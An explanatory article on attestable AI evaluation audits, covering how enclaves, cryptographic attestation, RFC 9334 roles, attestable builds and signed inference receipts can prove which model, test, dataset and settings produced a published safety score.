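# Attestable audits: proving that an AI evaluation ran inside a trusted enclave

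## What has to be proved about an evaluation run, and what an enclave is

An attestable audit tests an AI model inside an enclave, a region of a computer that the processor isolates from whoever operates the machine. The hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded there, which an outsider can check without seeing the model or the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed the scheme under that name in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and built a prototype.

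The scheme is meant for a common situation. A developer keeps a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on its own servers and announces that the model gave harmful answers to 2 per cent of the questions in a safety test. The questions are secret too, so readers have to take the developer's word for the result.

That percentage contains five claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true:

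- This model: the developer tested the weights it names, and not a more cautious variant that it prepared for the occasion.
- This test code: the program that put the questions and graded the answers is the one the auditor approved. Grading rules matter more than one might expect. When Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed Llama 3.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it scored 51.4 per cent, or 57.4 per cent if they left out the answers that their code could not parse.
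- This dataset: the model faced all of the questions, unaltered, and no easier selection from them.
- These settings: the instructions, the number of worked examples in the prompt, the randomness of the sampling. An uncompressed copy of the same model scored 58.9 per cent without worked examples, against a published 66.7 per cent with five of them, and Schnabl and colleagues put that gap down to prompting.
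- This result: the number in the announcement is the number that came out.

A proof also has to show that all five belong to the same run. A genuine model fingerprint and a genuine score are no use together if the score came from a different run.

### Why an outsider cannot simply rerun the test

The usual way to check a doubtful evaluation result is to rerun the evaluation. Anyone who has the test can do this for an open-weight model by downloading the weights and running the test on their own machines. If the model and the test are both private, the model's owner and the test's owner each have only part of what the rerun needs, and each has good reasons not to share it.

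A model's weights are an enormous investment for the developer, and their capabilities may be dangerous if misused. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report in *Double Blind Evals* that some evaluators get direct access to the weights when they need to look inside the model, but these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. The researchers know of no outside evaluator who received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

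The auditor worries that once the questions reach the developer, they can end up in the next model's training data, even without anyone cheating, so that its score partly measures memory. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data for roughly half of 31 models, and a 2026 study by Schaeffer and colleagues in which such contamination inflated scores, more so in larger models. Testing through the developer's API, the interface through which customers send prompts, doesn't prevent this, because the prompts arrive in plain text on the developer's machines. Contracts and promises to log nothing do help. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, credit them with having long kept outside prompts confidential. But the auditor still has to trust the developer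 to keep its promises, and has little chance of noticing an accidental leak.

So one side has had to take the risk. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for this kind of collaboration, says in its announcement *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that this was true of every earlier evaluation of a proprietary model. A regulator, customer or journalist who belongs to neither side is in a worse position, because they would need both secrets. They can ask their own questions through the API, but they can't repeat the reported test or tell whether the model that answers is the one that earned the score.

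Enclaves offer a way around this, because both sides can put their secrets into a machine that neither can look inside. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried the idea with OpenMined on public material: the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The 2026 pilot that Trask and colleagues describe used real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons.

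The pilot also shows how easily a proof can leave out one of the five claims. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers, and MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that only AVERI did so. The grading seems to have taken place outside the enclave. If so, hardware attestation can cover the answers but not the score. The evidence for the score is AVERI's word, which may be perfectly reliable but is not hardware proof.

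### Evaluation services in 2026

Commercial evaluation services offer much less than this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy published in September, rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use, based on vendor documents saved on 22 May 2026. One is evaluation reporting, a record of which model took which test with what result. Ansari found three vendors with a product for it: Amazon Web Services (AWS) with Bedrock, OpenAI with its Evals platform, and Google with Vertex AI. None of the three signs the results cryptographically, so a reader has to take the report's integrity on trust. OpenAI had by then scheduled its platform for shutdown on 30 November 2026.

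Ansari therefore rates descriptive reports as deployable now and cryptographically attestable results as needing research, a category that the taxonomy puts at roughly five to ten years. That timeline looks slow, since Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype in 2025 on rented AWS machines, and Ansari attributes the absence of enclave-run models from vendors' APIs to product decisions rather than missing technology. Anthropic and Google already sign pieces of their models' reasoning so that their systems can recognise those pieces when a customer sends them back. Signing an evaluation report would be a modest step from there, although a signature alone would leave most of the five claims unproved. The finding also covers only the evaluation tools that three firms offer their customers, as documented on one date, and not every private arrangement between a developer and an auditor.

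### Hashes, signatures and nonces

Enclave proofs rest on three cryptographic tools, all of them much older than the present generation of AI.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 hexadecimal digits whether the input is a word or a model of several hundred gigabytes. Its output for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one, or to work back from the hash to the file. A developer can therefore commit to a set of weights without revealing them by publishing their hash. A hash hides its input only if the input is hard to guess. If the input is a yes-or-no answer, anyone can hash both words and see which one matches.

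A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key sk secret and publishes the public key pk. To sign a message m, the owner computes σ = Sign(sk, m). Anyone can then run Verify(pk, m, σ), which accepts only if the holder of sk signed exactly those bytes. A valid signature doesn't prove that the message is true, because a developer can sign an invented score.

A nonce is a random value used only once. The checking party sends one and accepts the signed reply only if it contains that nonce. A reply recorded before the nonce was created would not contain it, so the checking party would reject it.

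### How an enclave works

On an ordinary rented server the operator can see everything. The hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can read the memory of each. The operator could also run a different program from the one the customer sent and return made-up results. Trask and colleagues call these failures of privacy and of veracity, and an evaluation has to worry about both: the first exposes the weights and the questions, the second falsifies the score. The two are connected, as Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out. Hardware secrecy is worth nothing if the program inside sends the data to another server, so anyone who wants privacy first has to know which program is running. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the technical name for an enclave.)

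The first property of an enclave is isolation. The processor sets aside a region of memory and blocks all software outside it from accessing it, including the operating system and the hypervisor, which normally have higher privileges than other software on the machine.

Most of an enclave's data must be stored in memory chips outside the processor, where someone with physical access to the machine could get at it, so the processor encrypts the data before sending it out. In the confidential virtual machines that Trask and colleagues describe, the chip creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts, destroys it when the enclave stops, and never lets software read it. An operator who inspects the memory finds ciphertext but can still observe the pattern of memory accesses, which is one of several weaknesses that attackers have exploited in enclave hardware.

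Next comes measurement. As the enclave starts, each layer of software passes through the hash function before it gets control, and the hardware or firmware folds the result into a protected register. The rule for doing so has this general form:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function, R is the register, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on all the components and their order. If someone swaps the grading program for a more lenient one, the measurement changes.

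A measurement is a hash that doesn't by itself show what software is running. Outsiders can interpret it if they can build the same software from its source code, bit for bit, and get the same hash. Trask and colleagues note that one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

A measurement can also leave out inputs that change a program's behaviour. Gloria Z cites an audit of a WhatsApp design in which the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised such gaps, including feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments. In an evaluation, these inputs are the settings. The measurement can also miss changes made after the enclave has loaded its software. In an example from Trask and colleagues, a remote-login service is left on, and an administrator logs in and edits the code after the signed hash has gone out. Builders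 of enclave software remove such services for this reason.

The measurement then has to reach the outside world in a form that the operator can't forge. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private signing key that the operator can't extract. When the enclave's software requests it, the hardware signs an attestation document containing the measurements and a small field of data that the software chooses. Schnabl and colleagues write the document as ({d, …}, PCR, σ), where d is the chosen data, PCR stands for the registers that hold the measurements, and σ is the signature over the rest.

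At start-up, the enclave can generate its own key pair and put the public key in the document's small data field. The developer and the auditor each check the document, then the developer encrypts the weights with that key and the auditor encrypts the questions. Whoever runs the machine passes along both encrypted packages, but only this enclave can open them.

A signature from an unknown key would prove very little, so the last piece is a chain of certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular owner, here a genuine chip, and the chain leads up to a root key that the manufacturer holds. Trask and colleagues have each participant follow the chain, look for their own nonce, and compare the measurements with the values they expect before sending any secret. Participants can also refuse firmware older than a version they choose. *Making AI-Assisted Grant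 Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of the evidence depends on the particular enclave technology, how current the list of expected values is, and the vendor's own attestation service. Trust in the vendor matters because, as Gloria Z observes, anyone who obtains a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle sign a document for any measurement they like without running the software.

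### Single programs, virtual machines and AWS Nitro

Enclaves differ in how much software they hold and in whom they force the user to trust.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single program. The operating system stays outside the enclave, so a user has to trust little beyond Intel and the protected program. But developers had to write their programs specially for SGX, and the early versions offered so little memory that machine learning was hard to fit in.

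A confidential virtual machine puts a complete virtual computer, with its own operating system, into the enclave. Intel sells this as Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD as SEV-SNP. Ordinary software runs with few changes, so most recent proposals for AI use this design. The user still has to trust the chip maker, including firmware that outsiders can't inspect, and now also the operating system, the start-up code and everything else in the image. The user doesn't have to trust the cloud company, provided that it doesn't collude with the chip maker.

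Using a cloud company's attestation services is convenient, but it can mean having to trust that company again. The Gemini pilot ran on Intel TDX in Google's cloud, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report. Google also owned the model under test. AVERI accepted the overall arrangement, but a sceptical outsider would want someone other than Google to sign and verify the report.

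AWS Nitro Enclaves instead rely on AWS's own hypervisor to separate the enclave from the rented machine that launched it. The same hypervisor generates the attestation document, according to AWS's technical documentation, *Cryptographic attestation*. The document can carry six measurements. Three cover the enclave image as a whole, the kernel with its start-up code, and the applications. The others identify the rented machine, the access role assigned to it, and the certificate that signed the image. If the enclave is started in debug mode, all the measurements are zeros, and a checker should reject the document. AWS also includes a timestamp and signs the document with P-384, a standard elliptic-curve scheme.

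Schnabl and colleagues reasonably group Nitro with TDX and SEV-SNP by what fits inside, since all three hold a full virtual machine, but Nitro requires more trust in a single company. If TDX runs in a cloud not operated by Intel and verification is independent, the cloud operator and Intel would have to conspire to fake a result. AWS both runs and vouches for a Nitro machine, so it could fake a result alone. Schnabl and colleagues do say that participants must trust AWS as the vendor. This may be acceptable for an audit between two firms that have no particular influence over AWS, but an audit of one of Amazon's own models on Nitro would persuade few people who didn't already trust Amazon.

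### A small example

Suppose an auditor writes a test program, fixes the settings inside it, and publishes the source. Anyone who builds the program gets the same measurement, P. The developer's model file and the auditor's question file are both secret. A reader who wants to check the score sends a nonce, n.

1. The enclave starts with the test program, and the hardware records P. The developer and the auditor check an attestation document for the enclave's fresh public key, then send in their files encrypted.
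2. The program computes h_M, the hash of the model file, and h_T, the hash of the question file. It runs the test and gets a score s, say 0.98.
3. It computes d = H(h_M ‖ h_T ‖ s ‖ n), puts d into the data field, and asks the hardware for a second attestation document, which contains d and P under the signature σ.
4. The developer publishes this document together with h_M, h_T, s and n.

The reader follows the certificates from σ up to the manufacturer, compares P with the value from an independent build, and recomputes d from the four published items. If the developer has changed 0.98 to 0.99, the recomputed d won't match the signed one. The developer could instead write a program that always reports 0.99 and run it in a genuine enclave. The signature would be valid, but the measurement would not be P.

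Someone who finds the score a year later can't have chosen n, so they have to rely on a timestamp or on whoever chose n. They also see only that a file with hash h_M scored 0.98 on a file with hash h_T. To connect the first hash with a product and the second with a respectable test, someone has to publish the expected values and vouch for them. RFC 9334, an internet standard for remote attestation, names the parties who publish these values, those who judge the document, and those who act on the judgement.

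## RFC 9334: who vouches for what in remote attestation

At the end of that example, the reader has a validly signed document and several hashes, but still needs someone to say which hashes are the right ones. RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, gives names to the parties who can. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most of the internet's technical standards.

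The IETF published RFC 9334 in January 2023 as an informational document, not a standard. Its architecture defines roles and the kinds of message that pass between them, but not a message format or a way to send messages. Two products can therefore both follow RFC 9334 and be unable to read each other's output. Birkholz and colleagues warn that nobody can tell how well a design deals with the threats they list without a concrete protocol to examine.

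RFC 9334 also doesn't mention AI evaluations. Its one machine-learning example concerns a manufacturer that sells devices containing a model and doesn't want customers to copy it. The device proves its state to the manufacturer's server, which then releases the model or the key to decrypt it. An attestable audit begins in much the same way, when the developer checks the enclave before sending in the weights. But the example doesn't include a test, a score or an outsider who wants to trust the score, so anyone who applies the RFC to an evaluation has to work out which party fills which role.

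### Roles and messages

The Attester is the machine whose state is in question. It has at least two parts, which the RFC calls environments. The Target Environment is the software under examination. The Attesting Environment examines it by reading registers and hashing code, and records the findings as Claims, which are usually name-value pairs. Designers keep the two environments apart so that the software can't tamper with the findings about itself. A set of Claims that the Attester produces for someone else to judge is called Evidence. The attestation document described in the previous section is a typical example.

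Evidence means little to most people who receive it. The Verifier appraises it, and needs three kinds of input to do so:

- Endorsements come from an Endorser, normally the manufacturer, who vouches for things that the Evidence can't prove about itself. The usual example is a certificate for the signing key inside a chip.
- Reference values come from a Reference Value Provider, and describe what approved hardware or software should look like. They need not be exact matches. A range or a list will do, so a Verifier can accept any firmware from a certain version upwards.
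- The Appraisal Policy for Evidence comes from the Verifier Owner, who decides which checks the Evidence must pass.

The Verifier produces an Attestation Result, which can be a bare yes or no or a detailed list of findings. The Relying Party decides what to do with it by applying its own policy, the Appraisal Policy for Attestation Results, which a Relying Party Owner sets. The Relying Party's judgement is therefore separate from the Verifier's and can differ from it. For example, a Verifier might report a genuine chip with year-old firmware, and a newspaper might accept a score from that machine while a regulator refuses it.

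The Relying Party needs only the Verifier's key to check an Attestation Result, so it doesn't have to deal with every chip maker's certificates. But this also lets the Verifier deceive everyone who relies on its results. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice someone makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. A Relying Party that wants better grounds for trusting the Verifier can require it to attest too, for instance by running in an enclave and sending Evidence about its own software.

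The RFC allows one organisation to fill several roles, or several organisations to share a role. In the example at the end of the previous section, the reader followed the certificates, compared the measurement and decided whether to believe the score, and so acted as both Verifier and Relying Party. This arrangement requires trusting the fewest people, but the reader needs the skill to do the checks. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model and its services also verified the attestation report. The RFC leaves implementers to check that their security assumptions still hold when roles are combined.

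### Passports and background checks

Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes that the messages can take, and name them after everyday procedures.

In the passport model, the Attester sends its Evidence to a Verifier, which returns an Attestation Result. The Attester can keep the result and show it to any number of Relying Parties, as a traveller shows one passport at many borders. The procedure fails if the Verifier rejects the Evidence, if the result doesn't satisfy the Relying Party's own policy, or if the Attester can't reach the Verifier.

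In the background-check model, the Attester sends its Evidence to the Relying Party. The Relying Party forwards it to a Verifier without interpreting it and then acts on the Verifier's result, much as an employer checks with an applicant's former workplace.

A published score fits the passport model. The developer obtains one Attestation Result and posts it beside the score, and thousands of readers can check the Verifier's signature without contacting anyone. However, they have to accept the developer's choice of Verifier, and the result can become outdated. If researchers break the chip's firmware six months later, the old result still has a valid signature and still describes the machine as sound. An expiry date helps, and so does publishing the original Evidence, because a sceptical reader can then have it appraised again under current policy.

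The background-check model is better suited to a live check by a regulator. The regulator chooses the Verifier, which supplies the nonce and applies the current policy and list of known-bad firmware. However, the enclave must still be running to respond. If it shut down after the run, it can't sign a new nonce, so the regulator has to order a new run or accept the old Evidence.

The two models can also be combined. In one of the RFC's examples, a Relying Party does a background check and then hands the Attestation Result back to the Attester, which shows it to other Relying Parties. A regulator could do this after a live check, and the developer would then publish a result from a Verifier it had not picked.

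### Showing that the Evidence is fresh

Genuine Evidence can still mislead if the software has changed since the Evidence was produced. The RFC describes three ways to establish how old Evidence is.

With timestamps, the Attester signs the time along with its Claims, and the Verifier accepts the Evidence if t_check − t_sign is below some limit. The limit has to allow for small differences between clocks. Timestamps suit published scores because someone reading a year later can still see the date. But many enclaves have no clock and must get the time from the machine outside, whose operator may have a stake in which date is reported. On AWS Nitro, the reader relies on AWS for the date.

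A nonce needs no clock in the enclave, but it dates only the signature. An enclave could finish a test in January, keep the score, and sign it in April together with a nonce from April. To find out how old the score is, the Verifier needs one more number from the Attester, the time between computing the score and signing it:

(t_check − t_nonce) + (t_sign − t_score) < limit

The Verifier measures the first difference on its own clock and the Attester measures the second on its own, so the two clocks need not agree. The enclave can't sign a nonce before the Verifier sends it, so the sum is never smaller than the true age of the score. Suppose the Verifier sends a nonce at noon and checks the Evidence 20 seconds later, and the enclave reports that it finished the test 90 days before signing. The formula gives an age of 90 days and 20 seconds, whereas the nonce alone would suggest at most 20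 seconds.

This works only if the Verifier has reason to believe the reported interval. An evaluation allows a simpler remedy because the auditor controls the test program. The auditor can write the program so that it starts only after receiving a nonce, then signs that nonce together with the score. If the measurement matches the published program, the whole run came after the nonce.

Epoch identifiers replace the individual nonce with a shared one. A distributor periodically sends a new identifier to all participants, every Attester puts the latest into its Evidence, and Verifiers accept it if it is current or belongs to a short window of recent ones. A Verifier that handles many machines no longer has to remember a separate nonce for each. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* include a common format for such markers, in a version from March 2026. But the distributor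 becomes another party to protect. An attacker who can alter the identifiers can keep everyone in one epoch indefinitely. Secure transport prevents this, but an attacker who delays the identifiers can still get old Evidence accepted as new.

A single nonce per run seems enough for most evaluations. Epoch identifiers would become worthwhile if one body oversaw many runs at different developers.

### Layered and composite Attesters

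The software in an enclave starts in stages, and in the RFC's model each stage provides evidence about the next. In its example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating-system kernel. The final Evidence holds one set of Claims about the bootloader and another about the kernel. Designers must ensure that no layer can rewrite what the layer below recorded about it. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the Verifier accepts it because the manufacturer endorses it. Such a component is called a root of trust.

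An evaluation adds another stage. The hardware or its firmware measures the test program, and the test program then hashes the model file and the question file. In the RFC's terms, the test program is the Target Environment in the first step and the Attesting Environment in the second. The chip signs whatever 32 bytes the program places in the data field, and would do so even if the program had copied the model's hash from a text file without opening the model. The hash is believable only because the measurement shows that the program that ran is one that computes it from the model file.

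A composite device consists of several parts that each produce Evidence. The RFC's example is a large router with many slots, in which only the main slot can reach the Verifier. The main slot, called the lead Attester, gathers Evidence from the others, adds a description of how they fit together, and sends it all to the Verifier. A server whose processor and graphics chips each attest to their own state is also a composite device. The Verifier has to appraise every part, because one untrustworthy slot makes the whole router untrustworthy.

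### One evaluation run in the RFC's terms

The table uses the example from the previous section, in which the test program has measurement P, the model file has hash h_M and the question file has hash h_T.

| Role in RFC 9334 | In an evaluation run | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The enclave with the test program, the model and the questions | Evidence: the signed document with P and a digest of h_M, h_T, the score and the nonce |
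| Endorser | The chip maker, or AWS for Nitro | The certificate for the hardware's signing key |
| Reference Value Provider for the platform | The chip maker or cloud company | Acceptable firmware versions |
| Reference Value Provider for the test program | The auditor, or anyone who rebuilds the program | The expected P |
| Reference Value Provider for the questions | The auditor | The expected h_T |
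| Reference Value Provider for the weights | The developer | The expected h_M |
| Verifier Owner | A regulator, an auditor or a sceptical reader | The policy on what must match |
| Verifier | A checking service, or the reader's own software | The Attestation Result |
| Relying Party Owner | The management of a regulator or a customer | The rule for acting on the result |
| Relying Party | Whoever wants to use the score | The decision to believe it or not |

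The table shows the roles after the run. Before the run, the developer and the auditor are also Relying Parties, because each has to decide whether to entrust a secret to the enclave.

The score has no Reference Value Provider, because nobody knows the right score in advance. A Verifier can establish that an approved program reported 0.98, but it has no reference value to compare that score with, so it can only pass it on.

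Public audits are also hard to reconcile with the RFC's advice to take care over the confidentiality of reference values and appraisal policies, which can show an attacker how a system defends itself. Readers need those values to check a published score. The hash of a weights file is safe to publish, but publishing the test program lets attackers study its code for flaws, and an auditor who wants outsiders to check the proof has to accept that risk.

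### Secret weights have only one witness

Anyone can confirm h_M for an open-weight model by downloading the file, hashing it and comparing the hashes. If the weights are secret, only the developer can say which hash belongs to the model it sells, but the audit is supposed to test the developer's claim.

*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), which defines an IETF format, treats this kind of arrangement as normal and says that reference values for a component should come only from the supplier who knows it best. That makes sense for firmware, where Intel knows its own product and gains little by publishing a wrong hash. It works much less well here. Suppose the developer prepares an unusually cautious variant of its model, has it tested, and publishes the variant's hash as that of the commercial product. The signature is valid, the program matches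 P, the file matches the reference value, and the Verifier correctly reports that everything agrees. RFC 9334 warns that an attacker who can change a Verifier's reference values compromises the whole process, and here the developer can already choose that value because its role is to supply it.

Even an honest developer can run into trouble, because companies often serve compressed copies of a model, and each copy has a different hash. The Llama 3.1 results above show that these copies can also score differently. The RFC permits a Verifier to accept a list of hashes under one product name, but a score for one file on the list doesn't establish the scores of the others.

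The hash is still useful because it commits the developer to one file. A developer that publishes the hash before the test can't later claim to have meant different weights. An inspector with access to the production servers can hash the files there and compare. This comparison could be automatic if the commercial service also ran in an enclave that reported its model's hash. Proposals such as the Attested Inference Receipt would tie the record of a model's run to an enclave. Until a product has some such check, outsiders have only the developer's word that the hashed model is the one sold under the product's name.

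The question file has the same problem in reverse, since only the auditor can confirm its hash, h_T. This is less worrying when a body with a reputation to lose, such as MLCommons, publishes the hash, and when the auditor has no stake in the score.

### From source code to measurement

The test program is a better case, because the auditor can publish its source code. Readers can then see how it grades answers, but they still need to know that this code produces the measurement P. The enclave runs a compiled program, and hardly anyone can tell from a compiled file what it does. An attacker who controls the machine that compiles the code can alter the compiled program without changing the source. In the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, intruders altered the firm's updates this way, and many companies and government agencies installed them.

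The classic answer is a reproducible build, which gives everyone who repeats it the same file and so the same hash. Making a build reproducible is laborious. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual obstacles, such as timestamps, the order in which a disk returns its files, the name of the build folder, and digital signatures inside the product, which are deliberately random. The Linux distribution Debian took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image, and 2.0 per cent of the packages in its 2023 release were still not reproducible, down from 6.1 per cent in 2017. The method also protects people only if independent parties actually rebuild the software, and outsiders cannot use it when the source is secret.

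Hugenroth and colleagues propose compiling the program inside an enclave and having the hardware sign a statement that links the source code to the compiled binary. Their prototype runs on AWS Nitro.

1. A fresh enclave starts from a public, open-source image that contains the compiler. Its measurements are known in advance.
2. A small supervising program in the enclave opens a sandbox, a walled-off area for code that nobody has to trust.
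3. The sandbox downloads the source code and the build instructions and reports their hash to the supervisor. The supervisor accepts this hash once, before the build starts, and no later change to it.
4. The build runs in the sandbox and produces the finished program. The sandbox reports the program's hash.
5. The supervisor requests an attestation document that covers the image's measurements, the source hash and the program's hash.
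6. The document goes into a transparency log, a public list in which anyone can detect later changes, and the enclave shuts down for good.

The sandbox is needed because build instructions can run any command. The measurements don't cover changes made after start-up, so without the sandbox a malicious build script could rewrite the source hash and obtain a genuine signature on a false statement.

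To measure the slowdown, the researchers compiled nine smaller programs, including five packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible, and two very large ones, the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler. The whole set took 1 hour 22 minutes on an ordinary machine with a sandbox and 1 hour 34 minutes in the enclave, which they report as 14 per cent longer. With gVisor, a stricter sandbox that intercepts every request to the operating system, it took 2 hours 14 minutes, or 62 per cent longer. Starting an enclave added about 42 seconds on average, which these totals exclude. The slowdown varied considerably between programs. The text editor NeoVim compiled 10 per cent faster in the enclave than on the ordinary machine, probably because all its files were in memory, but 69 per cent slower with gVisor.

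These are averages of three runs on the researchers' own prototype, so the exact percentages are only a rough guide. They hardly matter for an evaluation anyway, because an auditor compiles a test program once per version and may then use it for many long runs. Even the slowest configuration is therefore acceptable.

This gives an auditor a reference value for P, with assurance that P was built from this source, by this compiler, on a machine that nobody interfered with. It doesn't establish that the source is any good. Somebody still has to read it, since a flaw visible in the source will also be in the compiled program. The researchers also used Tamarin, an automated protocol checker, which found no way to manipulate the code, the product or the build image undetected. That proof assumes that the enclave hardware is sound.

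The scheme also has a regress. To believe the attestation, a reader has to know the right measurement for the build image, which is itself compiled software. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest building the first image reproducibly from as little code as possible. They also describe combining reproducible builds with enclaves, which seems the strongest option for a test program that many people will rely on. Three enclaves from different manufacturers each carry out the same reproducible build. If the results are identical, a reader is safe as long as at least one manufacturer is honest, even without knowing which.

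The method is particularly useful when a developer won't publish its code. The software that runs a commercial model is often a trade secret, so outsiders can't rebuild it, and in an attestable audit P may cover that software. But an auditor can read the code in confidence and sign a statement about its hash, and an attestable build then shows that the enclave's program came from the code with that hash. Hugenroth and colleagues propose log entries for these code audits, and for revocations when someone finds a vulnerability in the hardware or a tool. They mention in passing that an enclave could attest to benchmark scores in the same way, an idea Hugenroth took up with Schnabl in *Attestable Audits*.

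### Formats for the messages

Since RFC 9334 leaves all formats open, the IETF's working group on attestation has been writing them separately. They are at different stages.

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines a standard package for Claims about a device, in either JSON, a common text format, or CBOR, a compact binary one. The IETF published the finished specification in April 2025 as RFC 9711, a Proposed Standard, which is the entry level of its standards track.

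*EAT Attestation Results*, or EAR (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026), uses that package for the Verifier's output. It is still a draft, which reached version 04 on 26 May 2026 and is waiting for another document it refers to. Each result must identify the Verifier and the time of issue, and give every Attester a status such as "affirming", "warning" or "contraindicated". A result can also name the policy that the Verifier applied and include the original Evidence, which a sceptical reader of an old score would want. The Attester's claims and those the Verifier adds go in separate fields. An evaluation score would belong with the Attester's claims, but someone would first have to define an entry for it.

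In one of the draft's examples, a confidential virtual machine has the status "affirming" although the Verifier has made no finding about the software inside. Fossati and colleagues explain that the platform's Verifier may not know the reference values for the customer's program, and that the Relying Party then has to complete the appraisal. In an evaluation, the customer's program is the test, so a reader who looked only at the status would learn that the enclave was genuine but not what ran in it.

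The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, or CoRIM, is a format for reference values and Endorsements that is further along. Version 12 is dated 1 November 2026 and is in the working group's last call, the final round of comments before the group sends a draft onwards. Its intended status is Proposed Standard. A CoRIM file can include the period for which its contents are valid and the names of those responsible for them. The draft also describes a model Verifier that records who asserted what. When a reference value matches a Claim from the device, the Verifier records that the supplier agrees with the Claim. Several parties can sign the same file, so a developer and an auditor who had inspected the weights could both vouch for h_M, which would be much stronger evidence than the developer's signature alone.

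The appraisal policy determines how much weight the second signature gets, and the working group's charter leaves policy formats out of scope. A regulator that wants two signatures on every weights hash has to write that rule for its own Verifier, and anyone who relies on the result has to find out what the rule was.

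## A signed receipt compared with a receipt bound to an enclave

The IETF's attestation formats carry claims about devices and verdicts on those claims, but they have no entry for what someone asked an AI model or what it answered. Several authors have proposed formats that record both. Two of these proposals, both from the summer of 2026, differ mainly in where the signing key is. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) describes a record that a company signs with its own ordinary key. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) describes one whose signing key belongs to a particular enclave.

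Both documents are Internet-Drafts, not standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. Chueayen works for Aqta Technologies and Tsyrulnikov for Cyntrisec. They submitted their drafts as individuals, and no IETF working group has adopted either one.

Neither draft is about evaluations. An AIR receipt covers one inference, meaning one request to a model and its response, and Chueayen's covers one decision about whether a request may go to a model. An evaluation run might consist of 500 inferences, a grading step and a final score. Tsyrulnikov puts receipts for several inferences outside the scope of this version. The drafts are still useful because they show what a signature proves and what an enclave adds.

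### A record signed with an ordinary key

Chueayen starts from a common dispute. A company's software controls which requests reach a model, someone later questions a decision, and the company has the only log of it. Outsiders can check a signed receipt without relying on the company's servers.

The receipt is a small JSON file with twelve required fields. Nine of them identify the receipt, the call and the organisation, and give a hash of the request, the model's name, the policies applied, the time, the issuer's public key and the signature. The outcome field contains ALLOWED (or PASSED, an older word for the same outcome), BLOCKED or SUPPRESSED. SUPPRESSED means that the issuer stopped a request because it detected a loop. The other two fields are a version number and an estimate of the money saved. Chueayen keeps the estimate only for compatibility and tells verifiers not to treat it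 as proof of anything.

The receipt has no field for the model's answer, and verifiers must reject a receipt with unknown fields, so recording an evaluation score would require a new version of the format. But a signed score would have the same strengths and weaknesses as a signed decision.

A verifier first checks that the receipt has every required field in the right form. It then compares the public key in the receipt with a copy from a source it trusts, such as a company's published key page. This comparison is essential because anyone can generate a key pair, sign a false receipt with it and include the matching public key, so that the forged receipt has a valid signature.

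Next the verifier rebuilds the exact bytes that the issuer signed. Two programs can write the same JSON record differently, such as by reordering its fields or writing 1.0 instead of 1, and any difference would invalidate the signature. Chueayen therefore requires a single format, with sorted fields, no spaces between them, and whole numbers written without a decimal point. Finally the verifier checks the signature, which can be done offline like the earlier steps. The signature uses Ed25519, a common scheme with 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures.

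A valid receipt proves that whoever holds the private key signed those fields, and that nobody has altered them since. Chueayen lists what it leaves open, with the kind of evidence that would be needed in each case:

- When the receipt was made. The issuer chooses the timestamp, so outsiders need a public log, a witness or a timestamp authority.
- Whether the claimed model ran. This takes attestation of the platform.
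- Whether the issuer left out any decisions. Someone has to compare the receipts with a record that the issuer doesn't produce.
- Whether the decision was correct. No evidence format can establish this.
- Whether old receipts are still good after someone steals the key. A thief can sign new receipts with old dates, so verifiers need a reliable history of which keys were valid when.

The second point matters most for an evaluation. In Chueayen's example receipt, the model field reads "gpt-4o", which is text the issuer typed in. An issuer could write that after sending the request to a cheaper model, or without using any model.

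Chueayen also allows each receipt to include a hash of the previous one, which makes it hard to remove a receipt from the middle of a chain unnoticed. However, an issuer can leave out a decision before adding the next link, or issue receipts that belong to no chain.

### Making the key inside the enclave

An AIR receipt records more about the inference. It contains the enclave's measurements, hashes of the model, request, response and attestation document, and details such as the running time and peak memory use. Sixteen of its claims are mandatory and two are optional. The receipt is signed with Ed25519, but a developer could fill in all these fields and sign them on a laptop. The link between the signing key and the enclave, which Tsyrulnikov calls key binding, is what makes the receipt attested.

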